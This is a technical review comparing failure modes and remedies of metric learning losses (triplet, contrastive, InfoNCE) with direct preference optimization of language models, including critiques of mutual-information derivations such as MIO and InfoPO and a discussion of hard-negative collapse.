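# Metric learning failures and pairwise preference tuning of language models: which recur, and which remedies carry over

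## The losses that embedding models and preference tuning share

Metric learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a model to turn each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers (a vector), so that similar inputs get vectors close together and dissimilar inputs get vectors far apart. This vector is called the input's embedding. Embeddings are useful for tasks that involve finding the nearest match. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gives image search, face verification and person re-identification (spotting the same pedestrian in different images) as examples.

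Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers train it further on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response labelled preferred and the other rejected. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

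Metric learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimise nearly the same loss. In metric learning, training with this loss can fail in well-known ways: the embeddings can all shrink to one point, the model stops learning from easy examples, and very hard examples can ruin the training. DPO may fail in the same ways, and the same remedies may help, but that depends on what goes into the loss in each case.

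### Anchors, positives and negatives

Suppose a birdwatcher has a photo of a wren and wants more photos of that species from a large collection. A retrieval system computes the photo's embedding and returns the photos in the collection whose embeddings are nearest to it. To train such a system, a developer picks one photo as the anchor, another photo of the same species as the positive, and a photo of a different species as the negative. The three photos form a triplet.

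Bird photos make a good test because visual similarity can be misleading. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* that two photos of one species can differ a lot in lighting and viewpoint, while photos of two species on similar branches in front of similar backgrounds can look much alike. A model that matches branches and backgrounds will put the negative closer to the anchor than the positive, and the loss has to correct that error.

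The classic contrastive loss treats the positive pair and the negative pair separately. Write $d_p$ for the distance between two photos of the same species and $d_n$ for the distance between photos of different species:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = [d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+$$

The bracket $[z]_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. So a positive pair adds to the loss only when its distance exceeds the threshold $m_{\text{pos}}$, and a negative pair only when its distance is below $m_{\text{neg}}$. Many implementations set $m_{\text{pos}}$ to zero. Musgrave and colleagues see a theoretical drawback in using the same thresholds for every pair, since some pairs are far more alike than others. In *FaceNet*, a paper on Google's face recognition system, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) similarly object that a loss on separate pairs pushes all photos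 of one person towards a single point, although recognition only requires them to lie closer to each other than to photos of anyone else.

Their system used the triplet loss instead:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = [d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+$$

Here $d_{ap}$ is the distance from anchor to positive, $d_{an}$ is the distance from anchor to negative, and $m$ is the margin by which $d_{an}$ must exceed $d_{ap}$. Schroff and colleagues used squared distances between vectors of length one, and a margin of 0.2. With the positive at 0.5 and the negative at 0.6, the loss is 0.1. If the negative is at 0.8 instead, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer changes the model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so a positive at 2.5 and a negative at 2.6 also give a loss of 0.1. The triplet loss is still in use, and *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences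 with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026) calls it a standard approach in metric learning.

### The logistic form of the triplet loss

Two small changes turn the triplet loss into a form that a preference-tuning researcher would recognise. The first replaces distance with similarity. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2 - 2S$, where $S$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The difference $d_{ap} - d_{an}$ then becomes $2(S_{an} - S_{ap})$.

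The other change smooths out the bracket. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, replaced $[z]_+$ with the function $\ln(1 + e^z)$, which fades out exponentially where the bracket cuts off at zero. Their reason was practical. In person re-identification it can help to keep pulling photos of one person together even after the triplet is in the right order. Apply that function to $S_{an} - S_{ap}$, with no margin, and the result is the logistic triplet loss:

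$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{S_{an} - S_{ap}}\right) = -\log \sigma(S_{ap} - S_{an})$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Xuan and colleagues write the same loss as

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{S_{ap}}}{e^{S_{ap}} + e^{S_{an}}}$$

which is perhaps easier to read. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive when the two candidates compete on similarity, and training pushes it up.

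The gradient gives the direction and size of each update:

$$\nabla L = -\,\sigma(S_{an} - S_{ap})\,\left[\nabla S_{ap} - \nabla S_{an}\right]$$

A gradient descent step raises the anchor's similarity to the positive and lowers its similarity to the negative. The factor in front of the gradient is a weight that exceeds one half when the negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is. The weight shrinks towards zero as the positive becomes increasingly more similar to the anchor than the negative is, which is called saturation. The same weight scales the updates for all three photos. The positive's vector moves in the anchor's direction, the negative's vector moves in the opposite direction, and the anchor's vector moves towards the positive and away from the negative.

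### How a language model scores a response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ denotes the model and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. The log-probability of a response quickly becomes very negative as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69.

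Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses this score directly. It trains the model to raise the log-probability of responses that somebody considers good, with no negative examples. SFT usually comes first and preference data second, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. They write that data as triplets $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the winning response and the losing one.

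Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use such triplets, has two stages. In the first, developers train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x, y)$. They assume the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons (1952), in which a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. The reward model's loss is therefore $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. This is the logistic triplet loss with a score in place of a similarity, so the resemblance to metric learning is older than DPO.

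In the second stage, reinforcement learning tunes the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

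### From reward maximisation to DPO

DPO replaces both stages with a single loss, and the derivation is short.

1. The objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Every response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the lot so that it sums to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by $e$, or about 2.7. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, shows why this is the best possible model: the objective rearranges into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, plus a constant, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two coincide.

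2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could write, which is too expensive to estimate.

3. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels.

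4. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference in terms of two language models. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The result, averaged over the dataset, is the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. The implicit reward of a response $y$ is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the tuned model's and the reference model's probability of it, or, written as a difference of logs:

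$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The difference $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$ is the reward gap, and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

The bracketed term raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the reward gap widens. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the language model can degenerate.

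The DPO loss takes about four lines of code, and training needs no separate reward model or text generation, which largely explains why so many groups adopted it. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, among the models that used DPO or a mixture containing it. He also thinks it is "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", because laboratories with enough engineers get higher peak performance from other methods.

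### The same formula with different contents

The embedding loss $-\log \sigma(S_{ap} - S_{an})$ and the preference-tuning loss $-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$ are the same function of two scores. The weights in their gradients, $\sigma(S_{an} - S_{ap})$ and $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, also have the same form.

Several groups have arrived at this from different directions, most of them by way of InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that sets one positive against many negatives at once:

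$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{S_{ap}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ap}/\tau} + \sum_i e^{S_{an_i}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is the temperature. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, kept a single negative in the sum and noted that the result closely resembles the preference loss. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, built an InfoNCE-type loss for any number of numerically rated responses. They showed that it becomes exactly the DPO loss when there are two responses and all the weight is on the better one. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, started from an estimate of mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) and presented DPO as a special case of contrastive learning.

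| Logistic triplet loss | DPO |
|---|---|
| Anchor | Prompt $x$ |
| Positive | Preferred response $y_w$ |
| Negative | Rejected response $y_l$ |
| Similarity to the anchor, $S_{ap}$ or $S_{an}$ | Implicit reward, $\hat r_w$ or $\hat r_l$ |
| Similarity difference, $S_{ap} - S_{an}$ | Reward gap, $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$ |
| One over the temperature, $1/\tau$ | $\beta$ |
| Margin $m$ (zero in the plain logistic form) | None in plain DPO; some variants add one |

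Some rows fit better than others. The match between anchor and prompt is loose because a prompt cannot swap places with a response, whereas an anchor is a photo like any other, with its own vector that training moves, and can swap places with its positive.

The row for temperature and $\beta$ pairs two parameters that work in opposite directions. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published describes $\beta$ as a temperature, but $\beta$ multiplies the score while $\tau$ divides it, so a high $\beta$ corresponds to a low temperature. The two also have different effects. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) found that temperature controls how strongly the loss separates nearby points. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) shows that this happens because each negative's share of the penalty is proportional to $e^{S/\tau}$, where $S$ is its similarity to the anchor.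 If two negatives have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the closer one gets 1.2 times the penalty of the other at $\tau = 1$ and 7.4 times at $\tau = 0.1$. In pairwise preference tuning, this effect disappears because the single negative gets the whole penalty.

$\beta$ controls how far the model must move before a pair saturates. A larger $\beta$ requires less movement, which keeps the tuned model closer to its reference. The weight on a pair falls to 0.05 when the reward gap reaches 2.94. To reach that gap, the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of about six trillion at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, but only about 360 at $\beta = 0.5$, the value used for the summarisation task.

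### Where the two part ways

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so $S_{ap} - S_{an}$ cannot exceed 2. Without a temperature, the weight in the logistic triplet loss cannot drop below 0.12, however well the model has separated the photos. Losses on normalised vectors usually multiply the similarity by a constant for this reason, and the face-recognition paper *CosFace* (2018) derives a minimum for that constant. A log-probability, by contrast, cannot exceed zero but has no lower limit, so the implicit reward of a response also has an upper limit but no lower one. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a response with a reference log-probability of −69 can have a reward of at most 6.9. Most of the room for widening the reward gap therefore comes from lowering the rejected response's reward.

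The loss can therefore improve while the preferred response becomes less likely, which is usually called likelihood displacement. Suppose both responses start at a log-probability of −69, and training moves the preferred one to −74 and the rejected one to −89. The reward gap is now 1.5 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20, although the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely. Chen and colleagues make the general point that DPO adjusts only relative rewards, so the reward of even the best response may fall while the loss improves. The triplet loss also allows both similarities to fall together, but only by a limited amount.

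Probabilities also have to sum to one over all possible responses, while similarities do not. An embedding model can collapse, mapping every photo to nearly the same vector, so that every similarity is close to 1. A language model cannot make every response likely. Any probability the rejected response loses has to go to other responses, but the DPO loss does not require it to go to the preferred one. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each have a probability of 1%. If the rejected one falls to 0.1% and the preferred one stays at 1%, the loss goes down, even though the missing 0.9% has gone to responses outside the dataset.

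The supply of negatives differs too. Hermans and colleagues trained one of their networks on batches of 32 people with four photos each, so every anchor had 124 negatives, and the training loop could choose among them using the model's current embeddings. DPO usually has one rejected response per prompt, from a dataset collected before training, though in one experiment Rafailov and colleagues made six pairs per prompt from four sampled responses. The photos in a metric learning dataset are also fixed, but any wren can serve as a negative for any sparrow, whereas a response to one prompt is mostly useless as a rejected response to another.

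"Negative" also has a slightly different meaning in the two settings. In metric learning, a negative belongs to a different class, as a sparrow does when the anchor is a wren. In preference tuning, a rejected response is only the worse of two, and may be a good answer that was slightly less preferred. Zhu and colleagues regard the definition of negatives as the main difference between the two losses. Ordinary contrastive learning treats a distorted copy of an image as a positive for the original, whereas their method uses the model's answer to a question about the distorted copy as the rejected response.

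Finally, DPO's implicit reward measures change from a reference model, whereas the similarity between two photos depends only on the current embedding model. Training normally starts from the reference model, so every pair begins with a reward gap of zero and a weight of one half, regardless of the probabilities the model initially assigns to the two responses. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −60. Once training has opened a reward gap of 1.5 at $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight has dropped to 0.18, as it would for any other pair with that gap, but the model still assigns the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the preferred one.

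## Three views on how far the comparison goes

Researchers who agree that the two losses have the same form disagree about what follows from it. Some hold that preference tuning is contrastive learning, so it inherits that field's defects and remedies (the inheritance view). Others think the resemblance is only formal, and that DPO fails because of how language models assign probabilities (the mechanism view). A third group doubts that the choice of loss matters much in either field, compared with the data and the effort that goes into tuning (the tuning view).

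### The inheritance view

If this view were right, people who tune language models could use the large literature on why contrastive learning fails instead of rediscovering its findings.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, took the comparison literally and used a logistic triplet loss. They worked mainly with simulated robots and with people's comparisons of short recordings of behaviour. The anchor is the policy (the model that picks the robot's actions), the positive is the recording people preferred, and the negative is the other recording. The distance from the policy to a recording is the average difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. An and colleagues noticed that the score stays the same when both distances grow by the same amount, so the policy can drift away from good and bad behaviour alike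 without penalty. To prevent this, they multiplied the distance to the negative by a constant below one. With a constant of 0.5, a policy that moves one unit further from both recordings gets only half a unit of credit for moving away from the negative, so its score falls.

Metric learning also borrows from preference tuning. *SemPA* (2026) uses DPO to improve sentence embeddings and justifies this by treating DPO and contrastive learning as two cases of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings.

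### From mutual information to the DPO loss

Lv and colleagues wanted a firmer basis than a likeness between formulas, and looked for it in mutual information. The mutual information of two variables is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is hard to compute, but the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives a lower limit:

$$I(Y;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\left[e^{T}\right]$$

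The first average is over pairs that occur together, and the second is over pairs matched at random. The critic, $T$, is any function that scores a pair. The better the critic separates real pairs from random ones, the closer the bound comes to the true value. The MINE estimator uses a neural network as the critic and trains it to raise the bound.

The route from there to DPO has four steps.

1. Suppose that the preferred responses come from one language model, $\pi_c$, and the rejected ones from another, $\pi_r$. The aim is for the tuned model to share as much information as possible with $\pi_c$ and as little as possible with $\pi_r$.

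2. Add the rejected responses to the second average in the bound. Since $e^T$ is always positive, this can only lower the result, which therefore remains a lower bound.

3. Estimate the averages from a single preferred and a single rejected response, with critic scores $T_w$ and $T_l$. The bound becomes $\log \frac{e^{T_w}}{e^{T_w} + e^{T_l}}$, or $\log \sigma(T_w - T_l)$, which is the logistic triplet loss with its sign reversed.

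4. Choose the critic $T_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_c(y_w \mid x)}$ for the preferred response, and the same with $\pi_r$ for the rejected one. Put the reference model in the place of $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, scale by $\beta$, and the result is DPO.

The expression in step 3 can never exceed zero, and mutual information is never negative, so the expression is a valid but uninformative lower bound. That may not matter, because training uses only the gradient. Step 4 is the main difficulty, because DPO divides by the reference model in both places, while the critic divides by two unknown distributions.

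To justify the swap, Lv and colleagues assume that $\pi_c$ is a reweighted reference model:

$$\pi_c(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\alpha r(x,y)}$$

For the reward $r$ they insert DPO's own expression, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z$. In terms of the preferred response's implicit reward $\hat r_w$, the critic then works out as

$$T_w = (1 - \alpha\beta)\left[\frac{\hat r_w}{\beta} + \log Z(x)\right]$$

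The $\log Z$ term cancels between the two responses, which leaves a multiple of DPO's reward gap. But this argument is circular, because it assumes the reward it is meant to derive.

The factor $1 - \alpha\beta$ makes things worse. In the derivation of DPO, $\alpha$ equals $1/\beta$, so the factor is zero. At that value, $\pi_c$ is the tuned model itself, so the critic compares the model with itself, every response scores zero, and the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does. With a larger $\alpha$, the factor is negative and training would favour the rejected response. The rejected response also needs the same factor as the preferred one, which it gets only if $\pi_r$ and $\pi_c$ are the same distribution.

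An appendix to the same paper derives the best possible critic for this bound. It is a different function, the log of the ratio of $\pi_c$ to an equal mixture of $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, and it does not involve the tuned model. Lv and colleagues decided against this critic because, they argue, it takes a lot of computation to evaluate and is prone to extreme values. The second objection is mistaken, because $\pi_c$ makes up half of the mixture and so the ratio cannot exceed 2. Lv and colleagues left this critic out of the version they submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference.

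The contrastive loss with one negative is DPO if the critic is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) simply define the critic that way. This shows that the losses have the same form, but it doesn't justify scoring responses by that ratio, and the score is where preference tuning differs from metric learning.

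### MIO and InfoPO

A theory of why DPO fails should also suggest a repair. Lv and colleagues blame the Donsker–Varadhan bound, whose estimates are noisy. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) shows that their variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Lv and colleagues replaced the bound with a Jensen–Shannon estimator, which had much steadier gradients in their synthetic test with one negative, although it was not consistently more accurate. They call the resulting method mutual information optimisation (MIO). In terms of implicit rewards, its loss is

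$$L_{\text{MIO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

The first two terms pull the preferred response's reward towards $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, from either side, and the last term lowers the rejected response's reward. Because no term contains the difference $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$, the first two push a preferred response that has lost probability back up regardless of what happens to the rejected one.

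Lv and colleagues tried MIO on a toy problem with four prompts and ten possible responses. When the rejected response started out very improbable, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response, but MIO did not. They then tuned Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on about 64,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the model scored 32.3% before preference tuning, 36.5% after DPO and 40.2% after MIO. MIO came first on five of eight benchmarks, but its lead was less than 0.1 percentage points on four of those five. The ICLR submission adds two more models, and MIO came first on seven benchmarks with Llama 3 8B and on all eight with Qwen2.5-7B.

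The MIO loss, however, has the same formula as the pairwise version of NCA, which Chen and colleagues had published the year before. They derived it from noise contrastive estimation, in which a classifier takes one response at a time and predicts which of two models generated it. Their own test used reasoning problems and the larger Mixtral 8×7B, whose average over eight benchmarks was 56.3 before preference tuning, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA.

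Xiao and colleagues also start from mutual information, but between a response and its label (preferred or rejected), given the prompt. They read DPO as the InfoNCE estimate of this quantity and replace it with another, known as NWJ after its inventors' initials. The InfoPO loss is

$$L_{\text{InfoPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

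The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred response, and its weight is constant. The second term pushes against the rejected response, with a weight equal to the ratio in that term. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely. Once that response's log-probability has dropped by 3, the weight is about 0.05. InfoPO is therefore close to SFT with a brief push against the rejected response at the start.

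Mistral-7B scored 32.1% on GSM8K when tuned with InfoPO and 21.8% with DPO, though two other methods did slightly better than InfoPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, its win rate was 21.6% with InfoPO and 12.5% with DPO. Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that InfoPO prevents the preferred response from losing probability, but in the captions to their training curves they describe only a smaller decline than with DPO.

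Lv and colleagues consider DPO's estimator too noisy, while Xiao and colleagues describe it as steady but biased. Xiao and colleagues are right about which estimator DPO uses. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced InfoNCE, shows that dropping the positive from InfoNCE's denominator turns it into MINE. With one negative, that leaves $T_w - T_l$, which has no logistic function and therefore no fading weight. Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate when trained with this unweighted version of DPO.

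But a better estimate of mutual information probably doesn't explain InfoPO's gains either. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) reports that when mutual information is large and batches are small, InfoNCE has low variance and NWJ has high variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore moved towards the high variance that Lv and colleagues were trying to avoid, yet both reported gains. There is also little mutual information to estimate here, because a label with two possible values can share at most $\log 2$ with anything. At that level, a variance that grows exponentially with mutual information has barely begun to rise. The link between better estimates and better results is doubtful even for embeddings. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) corrected InfoNCE so that it measured mutual information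 far more accurately, but the embeddings did not improve.

What MIO and InfoPO do have in common is a term that depends on the preferred response alone.

### The mechanism view

People who hold the mechanism view would expect such a term to help, for reasons unrelated to mutual information. DPO constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Because the responses share the model's parameters and often many of their words, an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, and Razin and colleagues trace the worst cases to pairs that the model represents similarly. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", arguing that the lost probability goes mostly to the response the model already favoured.

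Lv and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues provide unexpected support for this view. Both attribute the preferred response's loss of probability under DPO to the words it shares with the rejected response, without using mutual information in the explanation.

The reference model in DPO allows a failure that cannot occur in embedding training, in which the loss can keep falling while the model still prefers the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds its log-probability for the preferred one by at least the true reward difference divided by $\beta$. With a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 10, which means the reference model gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one, a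 ratio that is not large for long responses.

Still, the mechanism view can overstate the contrast. An embedding model also passes every photo through the same parameters, and the triplet loss also constrains only a difference. An and colleagues encountered the problem of equal shifts in a distance-based loss, without a language model. The mechanism view is most convincing where its explanations depend on features specific to language models, namely log-probabilities with no lower limit and probabilities that must sum to one.

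### The tuning view

Musgrave and colleagues argue that the choice of loss matters less for embeddings than published comparisons suggest, and Gorbatovski and colleagues argue the same for language models. The inventors of a new loss usually tune it carefully, but they may not do the same for the older losses they compare it with.

Lv and colleagues list NCA among the methods that MIO beats, although the two have the same formula. On GSM8K, MIO's reported lead over NCA is 2 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model, and its lead over DPO is 2 to 4 points. So a large part of the apparent benefit of a better loss could come from settings. In the ICLR submission, Lv and colleagues report trying $\beta$ from 5 to 10 for MIO but only from 0.01 to 0.15 for NCA.

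Baselines vary even more between papers. Lv and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both tuned Mistral-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and both report 43.65% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. But on GSM8K, Lv and colleagues give DPO 36.5%, while Xiao and colleagues give it 21.8%. Different grading rules may explain this gap, but it is larger than the improvement either group claims over DPO. The ranking of methods also changes. IPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed target for the gap, scores far below DPO in Lv and colleagues' results, at 3.7%, and above it in Xiao and colleagues', at 27.1%.

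The tuning view concerns benchmark scores, and it can be true alongside either of the other two views. Chen and colleagues found that the preferred response's probability fell under DPO and rose under NCA, both on preference pairs and on numerically rated responses. The two methods may differ in this way even if, after enough tuning, their models answer the same number of benchmark questions correctly.

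### What each view predicts

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and each view implies an answer to all of them.

| Question | Inheritance view | Mechanism view | Tuning view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does collapse recur in preference tuning? | Yes, in some form. The joint fall in both responses' probabilities is the likeliest counterpart. | No. Likelihood displacement is a different failure with a different cause. | Good settings should mostly avoid either failure. |
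| Do easy negatives merely stop teaching? | Yes. Their weight fades and they waste computation. | No. Pushing down an already improbable response can do damage. | They make little difference to final scores. |
| Should developers train on hard pairs? | Yes, short of the very hardest. | Not if the two responses have similar internal representations. | Correct labels and good responses matter more than difficulty. |
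| Do the remedies survive a fair test? | Yes. Margins, selected negatives and extra negatives should help in both fields. | Only those that support the preferred response's own probability. | Mostly not. The gains shrink when every loss gets equal tuning. |

One result on hard pairs supports the inheritance view. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses as rejected responses the ones that the current model's log-probabilities least distinguish from good ones, and reports better scores than existing methods on alignment benchmarks. This does not refute the mechanism view, whose warning is about pairs with similar internal representations, because a rejected response can be very probable without resembling the preferred one.

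Adding a margin is a better way to test the inheritance view against the mechanism view than looking at the success of MIO or InfoPO, which both views predict. A margin should help if the inheritance view is right, because it comes straight from metric learning. If the mechanism view is right, it should do nothing to stop likelihood displacement and may make it worse, since the easiest way to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is to lower the rejected response's likelihood further.

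## How hard negatives collapse an embedding model

When an embedding model collapses, it gives every photo nearly the same vector, so a search for wrens returns birds more or less at random. Martzloff, Posocco and Ferré (2023), in *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse*, distinguish this from a milder intra-class collapse, in which all the wrens map to one point and all the sparrows to another. Retrieval can still work after intra-class collapse because wrens and sparrows remain separate.

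The triplet loss is designed to spread species apart, but a model trained only on hard triplets, whose negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, can lower its loss by pulling all photos together. With squared distances and a margin of 0.2, the loss is exactly 0.2 when all photos sit on one point, because both distances are zero. A triplet with the positive at a squared distance of 1.0 from the anchor and the negative at 0.1 has a loss of 1.1, so collapse would reduce it. The same is true of every hard triplet, since its loss always exceeds the margin. An easy triplet has a loss below the margin, so collapse would increase it.

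Once the model gets there, very little pushes it out again. Write $a$, $p$ and $n$ for the vectors of the anchor, positive and negative. While the loss is above zero, its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2(n - p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = 2(p - a), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial n} = 2(a - n)$$

All three vanish when the points coincide. Martzloff and colleagues describe an attractive and a repulsive force that both weaken as the points get closer. In early experiments, Hermans and colleagues noticed that squared distances made collapse more likely than plain distances, though they ran no side-by-side comparison. This may be because the gradient of a plain distance has length one however close two distinct points are.

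Even a successful training run can come close to collapse. Hermans and colleagues describe how the embeddings first contract towards their common centre, then pass each other to join their own clusters, and then spread out. They say training gets stuck if the embeddings can't pass each other, and they blame this on a large margin combined with a small initial spread. The loss curve is a poor guide to whether training is stuck, because a model that keeps receiving new hard triplets can improve while its loss stays flat. Hermans and colleagues recommend watching the share of triplets with a nonzero loss, the lengths of the vectors and the distances between them.

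### FaceNet and the small-batch result

Schroff and colleagues, who chose negatives from batches of about 1,800 faces, reported in 2015 that choosing the hardest ones can produce a collapsed model early in training. To avoid this, they used "semi-hard" negatives, which are slightly further from the anchor than the positive is. The loss on such a triplet is below the margin, and collapse would raise it to the margin.

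Two years later, Hermans and colleagues successfully trained on the hardest positive and the hardest negative in the batch for every anchor, using batches of only 72 or 128 photos. The table gives mean average precision, which measures how high the right person's photos rank in the search results, for a network with batches of about 128. The soft margin is the logistic form of the loss.

| Choice of triplets | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1.0 | Soft margin |
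|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 48.4 |
| Hard triplets mined from a large part of the dataset | 16.6 | 61.4 | 32.0 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| Hardest within each batch | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

The middle row shows that hard negatives can give erratic results. The runs at margins of 0.1 and 0.5 got stuck, while the run at 0.2 did far better than random triplets. Hermans and colleagues think the hardest photo in a small batch is only moderately hard compared with the whole dataset. The dataset's hardest photos are disproportionately outliers, some of them mislabeled.

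However, the two papers differ in more than batch size. Schroff and colleagues normalised their vectors to length one and used squared distances, while Hermans and colleagues did neither in their final experiments. Nobody varied these choices one at a time, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them prevented collapse.

### Batch size and embedding dimension

In *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the two results by suggesting that the hardest negatives cause collapse when the batch is much larger than the number of embedding dimensions. Both earlier papers used 128 dimensions, but Schroff and colleagues had over a thousand faces per batch.

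The argument compares the model with an ideal one. Call an embedding triplet-separated if every photo is at least as close to all photos of its own class as to any photo of another class. Xu and colleagues measure how far the current embedding is from the nearest triplet-separated one, and they do so in two ways:

1. A Hausdorff-like distance, which is roughly how far the points of a class would have to move.
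2. The isometric error, which is the largest discrepancy between the two embeddings in the distance between any pair of photos.

By the isometric approximation theorem, a map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly. Xu and colleagues use this to show that an embedding's isometric error and its distance from the nearest triplet-separated embedding bound each other up to a constant factor. They also show that the loss on the hardest triplet matches the isometric error to within a factor of two. Training on the hardest triplets therefore amounts to moving the embedding toward the nearest triplet-separated one.

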